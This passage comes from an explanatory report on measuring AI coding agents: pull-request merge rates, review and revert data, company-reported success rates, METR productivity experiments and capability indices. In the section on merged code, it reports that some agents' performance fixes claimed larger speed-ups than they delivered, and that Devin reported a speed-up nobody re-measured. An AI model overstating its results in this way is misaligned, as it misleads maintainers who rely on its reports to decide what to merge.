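|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 65.3% | 82.6% | 87.1% |
| Claude Code | 52.5% | 59.0% | 91.5% |
| Cursor | 51.4% | 65.2% | 66.4% |
| Devin | 48.9% | 53.8% | 61.3% |
| GitHub Copilot | 38.2% | 43.0% | 80.5% |
| People | 76.8% | 76.4% | – |

Codex's merge rate rose 17 points between the first two columns, though their data end only about five weeks apart. The lower star threshold probably explains much of the rise, because it brought in many more projects and raised the number of Codex pull requests from 2,686 to 21,799. The tracker's figures are also rough, since it has to infer some agents' activity from public signals.

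Projects merge agents' documentation changes more often than their other changes. Li and colleagues found that projects merged 88.6% of Codex's documentation changes and 76.5% of people's. They merged 85.7% of Claude Code's, but that figure is based on only about 14 changes. Daniel Vaughan's *What 33,000 Agentic Pull Requests Reveal* (2026) describes a study of 7,156 pull requests from five agents, in which projects merged 82.1% of documentation changes and 66.1% of new features. *How Do Agents Perform Code Optimization?* (2025) found that projects merged 57% of agents' changes meant to make software faster and 65% of people's.

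Documentation made up 21% of Codex's pull requests in the 2025 data but only 8% of people's, which helps Codex's overall rate.

### How the mix of work can reverse a comparison

Suppose two agents each open 1,000 pull requests:

| | Documentation | Features | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 810 of 900 merged (90%) | 40 of 100 merged (40%) | 850 of 1,000 (85%) |
| Agent B | 95 of 100 merged (95%) | 450 of 900 merged (50%) | 545 of 1,000 (54.5%) |

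Agent B is better at both kinds of work, yet its overall merge rate is 30.5 points lower than Agent A's because people mostly ask it to build features. If both agents did equal amounts of each kind of work, Agent A's merge rate would be 65% and Agent B's would be 72.5%.

Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox, and Yu, Wang and colleagues found a real case in AIDev. For four of the five agents, projects merged a higher share of the pull requests that credited a co-author, usually a person, than of those that didn't. The gap was 41 percentage points for Copilot and 34 for Devin. With all five agents combined, projects merged 53.8% of pull requests with a co-author and 79.8% of those without, because Codex supplied 65% of the pull requests, had a high merge rate and rarely credited a co-author.

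These gaps mostly disappeared too. Devin's fell to 1.6 points when the researchers compared pull requests within the same projects. Copilot's fell to 4.8 points when they also left out pull requests with a single commit, many of which were drafts. Only 38 Copilot pull requests without a co-author remained, so a moderate benefit from human help is still possible.

### Agents and people in the same projects

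Barrak and colleagues show how much the choice of projects matters:

| Author | Merge rate | Difference from people | After adjusting for size, tool and month | Also comparing within projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 78.9% | – | – | – |
| Silent agents | 87.4% | +8.5 points | +6.2 points | −4.0 points |
| Disclosed agents | 76.3% | −2.6 points | −4.2 points | −10.4 points |

Silent agents have the highest merge rate overall because developers use them in projects that merge a larger share of pull requests. Those projects merged 86.2% of pull requests written by people, compared with 75.6% in other projects.

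The researchers then had language models sort most of the pull requests by kind of change, such as creating, repairing or upgrading infrastructure. In this set, which limited the influence of very active projects, the merge rate was 2.1 points lower for silent agents than for people and 8.4 points lower for disclosed agents. Adjusting for the kind of change left both gaps the same. But the categories are broad. A new configuration, for example, can be a few lines or a whole system.

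Some of the remaining gap has little to do with code quality. Silent agents did worst on upgrades, where their merge rate was 11.6 points below people's. The researchers read ten of the agents' refused upgrades and found that automation had closed four as stale and newer updates had replaced three. Another problem makes the gap look too small. An estimated 29% of people's refused pull requests were never meant for merging, compared with 3% of silent agents', so removing these pull requests would raise people's merge rate more than agents'.

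A stricter comparison looks at pull requests from the same developers in the same projects. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* summarises an earlier study that did this and found that projects merged Claude Code pull requests less often than human ones. This comparison mostly removes differences in reputation, but developers still choose which jobs to give the agent. They may also write careful instructions for some jobs and a single line for others, and no study has measured that.

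An agent's merge rate also depends on how each project treats agents. Russo found that the variance between projects in their tendency to reject pull requests was 2.4 times as large for agents as for people. Qi and colleagues found that the merge rate for agents' performance fixes rose with the agent's track record in the project, from 31–37% to 70%. This may be because maintainers come to trust an agent, or because developers keep using agents mainly where they already work well.

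### Who read the code before the merge?

The person who started the agent often also accepts its work. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) found that the submitter merged 77.5% of merged agent pull requests and 57.6% of merged human ones. Amplifying found no human reviewer for 54.5% of a sample of 268 merged agent pull requests in the summer of 2026.

Many merges are also very fast. In AIDev's selection of projects, Russo found that 58% of merged agent pull requests were accepted within six minutes. In a comparison within the same projects, 9.6% of agents' pull requests and 2.9% of people's were merged within two minutes with no recorded review or comment. A fast merge doesn't prove that nobody reviewed the code, because some developers will have read it in their own editor before opening the pull request, and GitHub doesn't record that.

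Review times differ widely between agents. Li and colleagues found that merged pull requests took a median of 18 minutes to merge for Codex, 3.9 hours for people and 17.2 hours for Copilot. In Kraishan's data, Claude Code's pull requests waited longest for a first human review, typically 12.6 hours. They were also much larger than people's, with a median of 495 changed lines compared with 52.

The reviewer may also be an AI. According to *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), of the agent pull requests that received a review, 58% were reviewed only by agents and 8% only by people.

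People sometimes improve an agent's code before it is merged. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* examined 364 merged agent pull requests and found visible human help in 15%. Half of these had a round of feedback, and in the other half a reviewer added commits. Help was visible in 29 of 49 Copilot pull requests but only 1 of 167 from Codex. The sample apparently had just eight from Claude Code, none with visible help. But an earlier study that Qi and colleagues cite found that nearly half of merged Claude Code pull requests needed human revision first.

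### Good code refused, poor code merged

Some projects refuse AI-written code whatever its quality. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026) examined 281 projects' AI policies and found that 76.2% permit AI code contributions and 14.9% forbid them. *You can contribute if you* (2026) found that the reasons for bans include poor quality, ethical objections to AI and uncertainty about copyright. The web browser project Ladybird doesn't accept pull requests from any outsiders, according to *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026).

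These rules probably had little effect on the 2025 merge rates. Russo found that only 7 of 316 projects had a rule about agents in force when an agent opened a pull request. Projects that ban agents may also receive few agent pull requests, in which case they would hardly affect the average.

To see whether merged code does what it promises, researchers have to run it. Qi and colleagues identified 1,262 agent pull requests that were meant to make software faster. Projects had merged 57% of the closed ones. The researchers re-ran 30 merged fixes that also changed a test:

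- 18 delivered the improvement.
- 3 made the software faster, but by less than the agent had claimed.
- 9 brought no significant gain or made it slower.

Fourteen of the 30 fixes also changed how the software behaved on inputs that no test covered. The researchers also ran 23 rejected fixes, and the claimed improvement held for 6 of them. They didn't choose either group at random, so these shares don't apply to all performance fixes. But maintainers do merge some fixes that don't work and reject some that do.

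For example, Devin submitted a fix to the company Cal.com and reported that it had cut a scheduling calculation from about six seconds to 70 milliseconds. One maintainer suggested a stricter speed test and another approved the change, but nobody reported repeating Devin's measurement. The first maintainer merged the pull request 1.1 hours after Devin opened it.

### What happened to the code after the merge?

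Kraishan followed 26,283 merged pull requests for 90 days and looked for reverts, which undo an earlier change. The revert rate was 6.1% for Codex, 11.5% for people and 14.5% for Devin. Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code had rates between 10.5% and 12.5%, too close to the human rate to distinguish from it. Kraishan found reverts by searching the messages of later commits to the file that each pull request had changed most. This method misses bad code that someone rewrote without mentioning a revert, and it may count reverts of other changes to the same file.

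Another approach is to follow individual lines of code, as *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) did in 182 projects from May 2025 to May 2026. Later commits changed or removed agents' lines about as often as people's, but the rate of corrective changes, such as bug fixes, was 46% higher for agents' lines. Agents' code also needed more maintenance in projects that merged more code without review. Skipping review may let more bugs in, or these projects may have weaker engineering in other ways.

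These results depend on how researchers measure them. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) reports 88 analyses of the same 854,139 lines. Code from agents that developers supervise, mostly Copilot, usually lasted longer than people's code. Devin's code changed sooner than people's in 15 of 22 analyses across projects when every line counted as independent evidence, but in only 3 when the researchers allowed for the fact that one commit often changes many lines in a project. The higher rate of corrective changes also depended on how the software sorted commits into bug fixes and other work.

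There is no good evidence that merged agent code is much less durable than human-written code, and the evidence that it needs more bug fixes is suggestive but not conclusive. Durability is also an imperfect measure of quality, since a line can survive because it works well or because nobody uses it.

### Why can a merge rate rise when the code hasn't improved?

Copilot's merge rate was 38.2% in the 2025 study and 80.5% in Amplifying's tracker. The models behind it improved in that time, but the way people use an agent can also change the rate. In Barrak and colleagues' data, Copilot's merge rate was 86.6% when developers submitted its commits and 70.3% when it opened the pull request itself. If those two rates stayed the same but developers went from submitting 20% of its work to submitting 80%, its overall merge rate would rise from 73.6% to 83.3%.

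Such a shift happened in infrastructure code, where disclosed agents' pull requests stayed between about 700 and 1,300 a month from June 2025, while silent agents' kept growing and overtook them in November. Developers may also learn which jobs an agent does well, or discard its failures before anyone else sees them. Maintainers facing more pull requests may read each one less carefully.

Merge rates can fall for similar reasons. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that the rates for Claude, Copilot and Devin were higher in the fourth quarter of its data than in the first, while Codex and Cursor had their lowest rates in the fourth. Codex may have got worse, or people may have started giving it harder work.

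Researchers could narrow down the cause of a rising merge rate by following the same projects over time, comparing similar changes, and recording who merged each one and whether anyone else reviewed it. If the merge rate rose in such a study while later bug fixes and reverts stayed level or fell, better code would be the most likely explanation. If they also rose, laxer review would be more likely.

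## How does AI coding perform in everyday work?

Developers can discard an agent's failed attempts before anyone opens a pull request, so merge rates on GitHub miss many failures. A company's own logs can include these failures. In September 2026, OpenAI published success rates for jobs its researchers gave to coding agents, and updated the figures in November. Google DeepMind released similar data with its Gemini 4 Argon model.

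Agents did much worse on this work than expected from their time horizons. The writer Ramez Naam estimates the gap at a factor of 33 to 41, but much of that may come from how the companies and METR measured human time. METR has also tested whether developers finish their work sooner with AI, which depends on more than how often an agent succeeds alone.

### How OpenAI counted successes

OpenAI's researchers chose the tasks during their normal work, and nobody had written hidden tests for them. In its September report, OpenAI describes using an "agentic classifier", an AI agent that judged whether other agents had succeeded. OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long a human would need, which was also an estimate because nobody had done them by hand.

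OpenAI left tasks with uncertain outcomes out of its success rate. Suppose a researcher asks an agent to find out why a training run keeps crashing, and the agent changes a setting. If the next run finishes, that is evidence the change worked, but if the researcher drops the project before trying again, nobody finds out. If 40 of 100 tasks succeed, 30 fail and 30 are uncertain, the reported rate is 57%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 70%.

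OpenAI also left out any point on its success chart with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

The September rates include successes in which a person helped. Over the previous six months, researchers had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. The November rates are for tasks that agents completed on their own. According to Naam, OpenAI also updated its methodology between the reports, so the two sets of rates don't form a single series.

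### What the agents completed alone

OpenAI gives these estimates in its November update:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also varied widely with the kind of work. The table below combines OpenAI's own summary with further rates from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and a Russian article, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026):

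| Kind of work | Unaided success |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for the systems that run models | 25% |

Some of these categories are broader than others, and the tasks in them may differ in length. Most of the lowest rates are for building software, the work that coding benchmarks are meant to represent. OpenAI uses "researcher" for everyone in its research organisation, including managers and people who build infrastructure.

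### Better agents or different jobs?

OpenAI warned that part of the rise in the success rate since March may come from changes in what researchers delegate. Like merge rates on GitHub, this rate can rise because people learn which jobs suit an agent, even if the model stays the same.

OpenAI's September report contains some evidence of such a shift. In January, agents mostly worked on research and infrastructure code. By August, they were also doing much more technical help and monitoring of training runs, the two kinds of work with the highest success rates in the table. If 80% of the jobs had been infrastructure, at 43% success, and 20% monitoring, at 79%, the overall success rate would be 50%. If the jobs had been split evenly, it would be 61%, even with no improvement in the model.

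Changes in what people delegate can also hide progress. OpenAI reports that its researchers increasingly hand over higher-level and longer tasks. A researcher who used to ask for a particular chart might now ask why an experiment failed. Grouping tasks by length only partly corrects for this, because a three-hour task in October may be vaguer or more unusual than a three-hour task in March.

The published rates don't show which effect was larger. To find out, OpenAI could save a sample of requests from March, along with the code and data as they were then, and give the same requests to each new model. It would also need to check the classifier's results against the judgments of people who know the project.

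### How much human help does Google DeepMind report?

Google DeepMind's data cover only one period, so they can't show a trend. Naam uses them to put the 80% time horizon at about nine minutes, meaning that agents succeeded at four in five jobs that would take a person that long.

Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026) reports that AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. AI can write most of the lines in a change while a person decides what to build, spots a mistake and asks for another version.

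The 88% and the remaining 12% aren't failure and success rates for unaided agents, because Google DeepMind didn't ask agents to make every change alone and count how often they succeeded. A person might have steered a change that the agent could have finished alone, or rewritten half of one that it couldn't.

### Are agents 33 to 41 times worse at real work?

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam compares the companies' data with what METR's time horizons would predict. METR hasn't measured time horizons for all the newest models, so he estimates the missing ones from a capability index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. Among the models METR had tested, the 80% time horizon doubled for about every five-point rise in the index.

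| | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| 80% time horizon at work | 16 minutes, after Naam's adjustment | 9 minutes |
| Extrapolated value divided by value at work | 33 | 41 |
| Extrapolated 80% time horizon that this implies | about 9 hours | about 6 hours |

Naam adds that the original *AI 2027* scenario overestimated the length of real tasks by a factor of more than 100. He also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% time horizon at work grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predicted.

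OpenAI's success rates support part of his argument without extrapolation. Agents working unaided succeeded on 46% of two-to-four-hour jobs, so they could not do four in five jobs of several hours. People who read METR's time horizons as the length of job they can hand over at work will expect far too much.

The size of the gap is much less certain, and some of it may come from the extrapolation. The longest 80% time horizon that Naam cites from METR's own measurements is about four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. That is 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes and 27 times Google's nine minutes. Newer models may well have reached six or nine hours on METR's tasks, but those values are estimates.

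Context could explain a larger part. METR's hours describe a newcomer to the work, and Naam accepts that an expert might be as much as ten times faster. He answers that the gaps are much bigger than tenfold. But the effects multiply:

| Possible part of the gap | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Extrapolating beyond four hours | 2.2 times | 1.5 times |
| An expert's time instead of a newcomer's | 10 times | 10 times |
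| What remains | 1.5 times | 2.7 times |
| Total | 33 times | 41 times |

Errors in the human completion times might explain most of what remains, since ErnestScribbler found that such errors could change METR's time horizons by a factor of 2.3.

This breakdown assumes that the companies estimated how long one of their own experts would take. OpenAI's September report refers only to "a human". If its estimates were for someone new to the code, the factor of ten would not apply, and the gap with METR's four-hour measurement would still be 15-fold. People who know the project could settle this by timing themselves on a sample of the same jobs.

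### Why the 80% figure is so sensitive

Naam raised OpenAI's figure to 16 minutes to allow for requests that were ambiguous or impossible, and for errors in the agents' tools. Test builders try to remove impossible tasks, but at work a researcher may ask an agent to do something that an expert would also fail at, such as fixing a bug that doesn't exist or using data that nobody saved.

A rough calculation shows how much such assumptions matter. It places OpenAI's two success rates at 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the middles of the two ranges on a scale of doublings, and draws METR's type of curve through them:

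| Data used | 50% time horizon | 80% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March rates | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October rates | 2.2 hours | 16 minutes |
| October, with 32% instead of 35% on the longer tasks | 2.3 hours | 28 minutes |
| October, if 10% of requests were impossible | 3.0 hours | 26 minutes |
| October, if 20% of requests were impossible | 4.1 hours | 44 minutes |

The October row's match with Naam's 16 minutes is a coincidence, because the row uses a different method, with no adjustment for impossible requests. The 80% values are also far below two hours, the length of the shortest tasks in the range, so success rates on shorter tasks would give a better estimate.

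Lowering a single success rate from 35% to 32% makes the curve steeper and almost doubles the 80% time horizon, but hardly changes the 50% time horizon.

The time horizon's growth rate also depends on the success level. Between March and October, the 50% time horizon in this calculation rose 2.6-fold, doubling about every five months. The 80% time horizon rose only 1.3-fold, which would mean a doubling time of about 19 months. Slow growth at 80% doesn't necessarily mean slow progress overall, since agents may have learned to complete more long jobs while still failing some short ones, perhaps because the short ones were badly described.

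The slow growth at 80% still matters to someone who wants to hand over work without checking it. It is weaker evidence that agents themselves are improving slowly, particularly if researchers gave them harder jobs over the same months.

### Do developers finish sooner with AI?

Between February and June 2025, METR tested how AI affected the speed of experienced open-source developers. The developers listed jobs on their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one. Otherwise, developers might have used AI mainly on easy jobs. Jobs took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39% longer.

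That slowdown applies to the tools of early 2025. METR started a second experiment in August 2025, which Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, describe. It covered 57 developers and more than 800 jobs in 143 code repositories:

| Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
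| Ten people from the first experiment, from August 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| 47 new people, from August 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both later intervals are consistent with no effect, but METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than estimated. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who did, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

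Suppose a developer has seven jobs that each take 2 hours by hand and 1.9 hours with AI, and three that each take 10 hours by hand and 2 hours with AI. If the developer submits only the first seven to the experiment, the measured time saving is 5%. Across all ten, AI would cut the total from 44 hours to 19.3, a saving of 56%.

Other problems affected the jobs that developers did submit. Some developers were less likely to finish jobs they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Some worked on something else while an agent ran and found it hard to say how long the first job had taken. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have put off people who expected work without AI to be slow.

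The results are weak evidence of how much AI speeds up developers, though METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that newer models make them materially faster. Comparing the results with those of the first experiment also doesn't show how much the models improved, because the jobs, pay and participants changed too.

### One fixed task, two models

Giving every participant in a study the same task prevents them from holding back the tasks where AI helps most. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot of this approach. Participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a script that fine-tuned a model, meaning it trained an existing model further. METR randomly assigned each participant either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6.

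People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 had achieved after eight hours, a speed-up of about 1.8 times.

Everyone in the pilot had AI, so the 1.8 figure compares two models, not AI with working by hand. It can't be multiplied by the results of the earlier experiments, which involved different jobs and measured time differently. It also doesn't mean that people with Fable 5 ended up with a script 1.8 times as fast. Gains often get harder to find as a program improves, so reaching one result in half the time may improve the final result only slightly.

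The task suits AI because a script's running time is easy to measure. A pilot in which people had to choose a research question or design a programming interface might give a very different speed-up. Using a fixed task prevents people from withholding tasks, but METR still had to choose the task.

### How can an unreliable agent save time?

Suppose a job takes a developer 60 minutes by hand. With an agent, the developer spends 15 minutes writing instructions and checking the result, and does the whole job by hand if the agent fails. The average time is:

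average time = c + (1 − p) × T

Here c is the time spent on instructions and checking, p is the agent's chance of success, and T is the time by hand. Using three of OpenAI's success rates as examples gives:

| Chance of unaided success | Average time | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| 79% | 28 minutes | 54% |
| 46% | 47 minutes | 21% |
| 25% | 60 minutes | none |

An agent that fails more than half the time can therefore still save work if checking is quick. If checking took 40 minutes instead of 15, even the 79% agent would save hardly any work.

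Developers also rarely start over when an agent fails. If five minutes of advice fixed half of the failures in the 46% case, the average time would fall from 47 minutes to 34, although the agent's unaided success rate would still be 46%. Mistakes that get past the check add time, because someone has to find and fix them later. TechRadar reports that apparently finished work from OpenAI's agents can need substantial correction.

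Running several agents at once further complicates the calculation, because a researcher might wait three hours for one job and still get more done in a day if other agents work during the wait. By October, OpenAI's agents were doing the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher each day, and more than two thirds of researchers ran at least four agents at once at busy times.

This helps explain why OpenAI's researchers value agents that often fail when working without help. When asked what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months, the researchers gave a median answer of 40% of their team's staff or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la...* (2026) reports that 27 of 28 preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career engineer plus a model from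 2024. These were hypothetical choices by people whose company makes the agents, so they are much weaker evidence than a timed experiment.

### Old jobs, new jobs and value

People who use AI also take on work they would otherwise have skipped. In May 2026, METR distinguished three kinds of gain from AI, which can differ widely: gains on old tasks, gains on new tasks and gains in the value of the work.

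Suppose Almanac's maintainer used to spend 40 hours a week on bug fixes and features. With AI, she does that work 1.2 times as fast but spends only 30 hours on it, which produces as much as 36 hours did before. In the other ten hours, she builds small tools that would have taken 100 hours by hand. If those tools are worth as much to her users as 20 hours of her old work, the gains are:

| Kind of gain | Size |
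|---|---|
| Speed on old tasks | 1.2 times |
| Speed on new tasks | 10 times |
| Value of a week's work | 1.4 times |

The tenfold speed-up is real, but she would never have spent 100 hours on the tools. Counting them as 100 hours of work would make her seem 3.4 times as productive.

METR also surveyed 349 technical workers, who estimated that AI increased the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2 times. METR sees reasons to doubt that the gain is so large, and its earlier research found that developers' estimates of their own speed-up can be quite unreliable.

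## How can results from different evaluations be compared?

Benchmark scores, time horizons and companies' success rates come from different tasks and graders, so a gap between two of them may have nothing to do with the models. Even two scores on the same benchmark may not be comparable. Researchers have tried to put results on a common scale using either cost in dollars or a capability index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

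### What has to match

Seven things should be the same before two scores are set side by side:

| Condition | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Model version and effort setting | Two releases share the name Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Scaffold | One agent has better tools for searching and editing |
| Token budget (how much text the model may process) | One agent runs out before it submits anything |
| Attempts | One score counts the first attempt, the other the best of four |
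| Task version | The builders repaired or replaced tasks between the two runs |
| Grader | Hidden tests judge one set of patches, a maintainer the other |
| Treatment of cheating | One evaluator counts a copied fix as a pass, the other as a failure |

METR first put GPT-5's 50% time horizon at 137 minutes. A commenter on *tdko's Shortform* noted that it could have been 161 minutes without "spurious failures", which don't reflect a lack of ability. The same model's time horizon was 214 minutes on the Time Horizon 1.1 tasks.

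Differences like this can distort comparisons between models. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 320 minutes on the newer tasks. This is 2.3 times GPT-5's 137 minutes on the original tasks, but only 1.5 times GPT-5's time horizon on the newer tasks. When both models were measured on the original tasks, the ratio was 2.1.

The best way to compare models tested in different evaluations is to run them again under the same conditions, but evaluators often can't or don't. A capability index instead links the evaluations through other models that took both.

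### How an index links benchmarks

The best-known index is the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI. It uses item response theory, which test designers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise as models improve. WeirdML, a machine-learning test, and ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles, have the same difficulty on this scale. A model needs about 35 more points of capability to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 on ARC-AGI, which has a steeper slope.

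Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by finding the values that best fit the scores. It doesn't use release dates or computing power.

Suppose three models have taken two benchmarks, both with a slope of 0.1:

| | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Model X | 50% | Not tested |
| Model Y | 88% | 27% |
| Model Z | Not tested | 73% |

Model X's capability equals the easy benchmark's difficulty. By the formula, Model Y's score of 88% on that benchmark puts it 20 points higher. The hard benchmark's difficulty is 10 points above Model Y's capability and 10 points below Model Z's. Model Z is therefore 20 points above Model Y and 40 above Model X, although X and Z were never tested on the same benchmark.

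The answer depends on the slopes. If the hard benchmark had a slope of 0.2, the same scores would put Model Z only 10 points above Model Y. Three models are far too few to estimate the slopes, so an index needs many models tested on overlapping sets of benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the index, used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which covers about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs.

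### What the index assumes

The formula assumes that each model has a single capability, which Ho and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification. The assumption fits some areas badly, including coding. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher on SWE-bench Verified than the formula predicted, and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which involves images as well as text, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Two models with the same index score can therefore differ noticeably at programming, and someone choosing a coding agent would learn more from good coding benchmarks than from the index.

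The formula also uses the same shape of curve for every benchmark. With a slope of 0.1, going from 50% to 73% counts as 10 points, and so does going from 73% to 88%. These steps are equal because of the curve Epoch AI chose, and nobody has shown that they represent equal gains in ability. A different S-shaped curve could change the gaps between models.

An index doesn't remove the mismatches listed earlier either. Ho and colleagues took many scores from outside sources, which generally don't use the same scaffold for every model. Epoch AI's *FAQ* adds that developers can optimise their models for particular benchmarks, which would inflate those models' index scores.

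The index has no natural scale. The formula would predict exactly the same benchmark scores if Epoch AI doubled every capability and difficulty and halved every slope, or if it added 100 to every capability and difficulty. Epoch AI therefore fixes the scale by convention, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Percentage differences between index scores are not meaningful because they depend on the scale chosen. GPT-5 scores 15% higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on Epoch AI's scale, but 46% higher on the scale that Ho and colleagues used, where the scores were 2.65 and 1.81.

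Small differences in points can also be noise. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154.0 (interval 151.5 to 158.4) and GPT-5.2 a score of 152.0 (interval 149.0 to 157.0). The intervals overlap, so it's unclear which model was better.

### Can index points be turned into hours?

Naam uses a rule of thumb of five index points per doubling of the 80% time horizon. Epoch AI's FAQ gives the same rate for METR's time horizon when the index launched, but doesn't specify a success level.

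Ho and colleagues tested how well the index predicts time horizons by fitting a line to about 60% of the models with known time horizons and checking it on the rest. The index explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. In their formula, each doubling of the time horizon corresponds to about 4.5 points on the index's current scale. Single benchmarks were usually less accurate predictors, and SWE-bench Verified was less accurate than guessing the average for every model.

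A strong overall correlation can still leave large errors for particular models. The table below applies the five-point rule to index scores from Epoch AI and compares the results with METR's time horizons:

| Comparison | Index gain | Predicted growth | Measured growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 to GPT-5, 50% time horizon | 24.2 points | 29 times | 61 times |
| o3 to GPT-5, 50% time horizon | 3.2 points | 1.6 times | 1.8 times |
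| GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.5, 50% time horizon | −0.1 points | None | 1.5 times |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to GPT-5, 80% time horizon | 8.4 points | 3.2 times | 1.7 times |

The rule is wrong by a factor of about two in the first and last rows, in opposite directions. Only the last row uses the 80% time horizon, as Naam's version of the rule does. Some of the error comes from the index. GPT-4's interval is 18 points wide, which is a factor of 12 in time at five points per doubling.

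This check isn't possible for models beyond the range of METR's tasks, where people most want to use the rule. Suppose a new model scores 20 points above one with an 80% time horizon of four hours. If the time horizon doubles with every five points, the new model's horizon is 64 hours. It would be 128 hours at four points per doubling and about 40 hours at six, and each of those rates is also consistent with the data.

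Another problem with Benjamin Todd's estimate of 30 to 40 hours for the best available models is that it uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the index. According to hugobowne, in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic combines internal benchmarks with external ones, so a point on AECI may not equal a point on Epoch AI's index.

ECI scores and METR time horizons may diverge for newer models. Marcus points out that Claude Mythos Preview was close to the existing trend on ECI, even though it reached the limit of METR's chart. The model may have improved more at software than at the other skills in the index.

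### Has AI progress accelerated?

An index is better suited to comparing rates of progress than to predicting hours. If models gain 10 points one year and 20 the next, the pace has doubled, whatever the size of a point. This comparison assumes that points are the same size at the top of the scale as at the bottom. Several organisations have used indices in this way, with different results.

Epoch AI found that the best ECI score rose almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, with the speed-up starting in April 2024. Growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024. In a follow-up in April 2026, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to early data and tested how well each predicted later models. For ECI, time horizons and a mathematics index, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, with the reasoning line roughly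 two to three times as steep.

A fourth measure, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't trained models for that test's conditions, which allow only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed an acceleration.

The three measures that show progress speeding up all lean towards programming and mathematics, so they don't confirm each other as strongly as three unrelated tests would. If benchmark builders added more programming and mathematics tests just as developers began training for them, part of the speed-up in ECI would come from the mix of tests.

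#### Anthropic

METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff, and published its findings in November 2026. The Indian Express reports that scores on Anthropic's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

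Anthropic had earlier published a figure of 1.7. METR's figure was higher because it included unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR also estimated that about 80% of the current acceleration came from using AI in research, but considered this number very uncertain. According to the report, as quoted by TheZvi, other causes probably played a large role in late 2025.

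Outsiders can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The public evidence includes informal polls in which staff using the newest internal model said they were about 12 times as productive. METR treated those answers as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount.

METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later acceleration look larger. Suppose a company's models gained 12 points a year and then 23, which is 1.9 times as fast. If 15 points a year would have been normal for the earlier period, the real acceleration is only 1.5 times. Naam attributes much of Anthropic's acceleration to its catching up with the leading models. But progress could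 be faster than the index suggests if automating more of the research speeds it up further.

#### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that leading models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version of Epoch AI's index. That is 17% faster than Epoch AI's own figure of 14 points a year since late 2024, but it is weak evidence of acceleration because the periods overlap and the two versions may contain different benchmarks. A pace 1.9 times Epoch AI's would be about 27 points a year.

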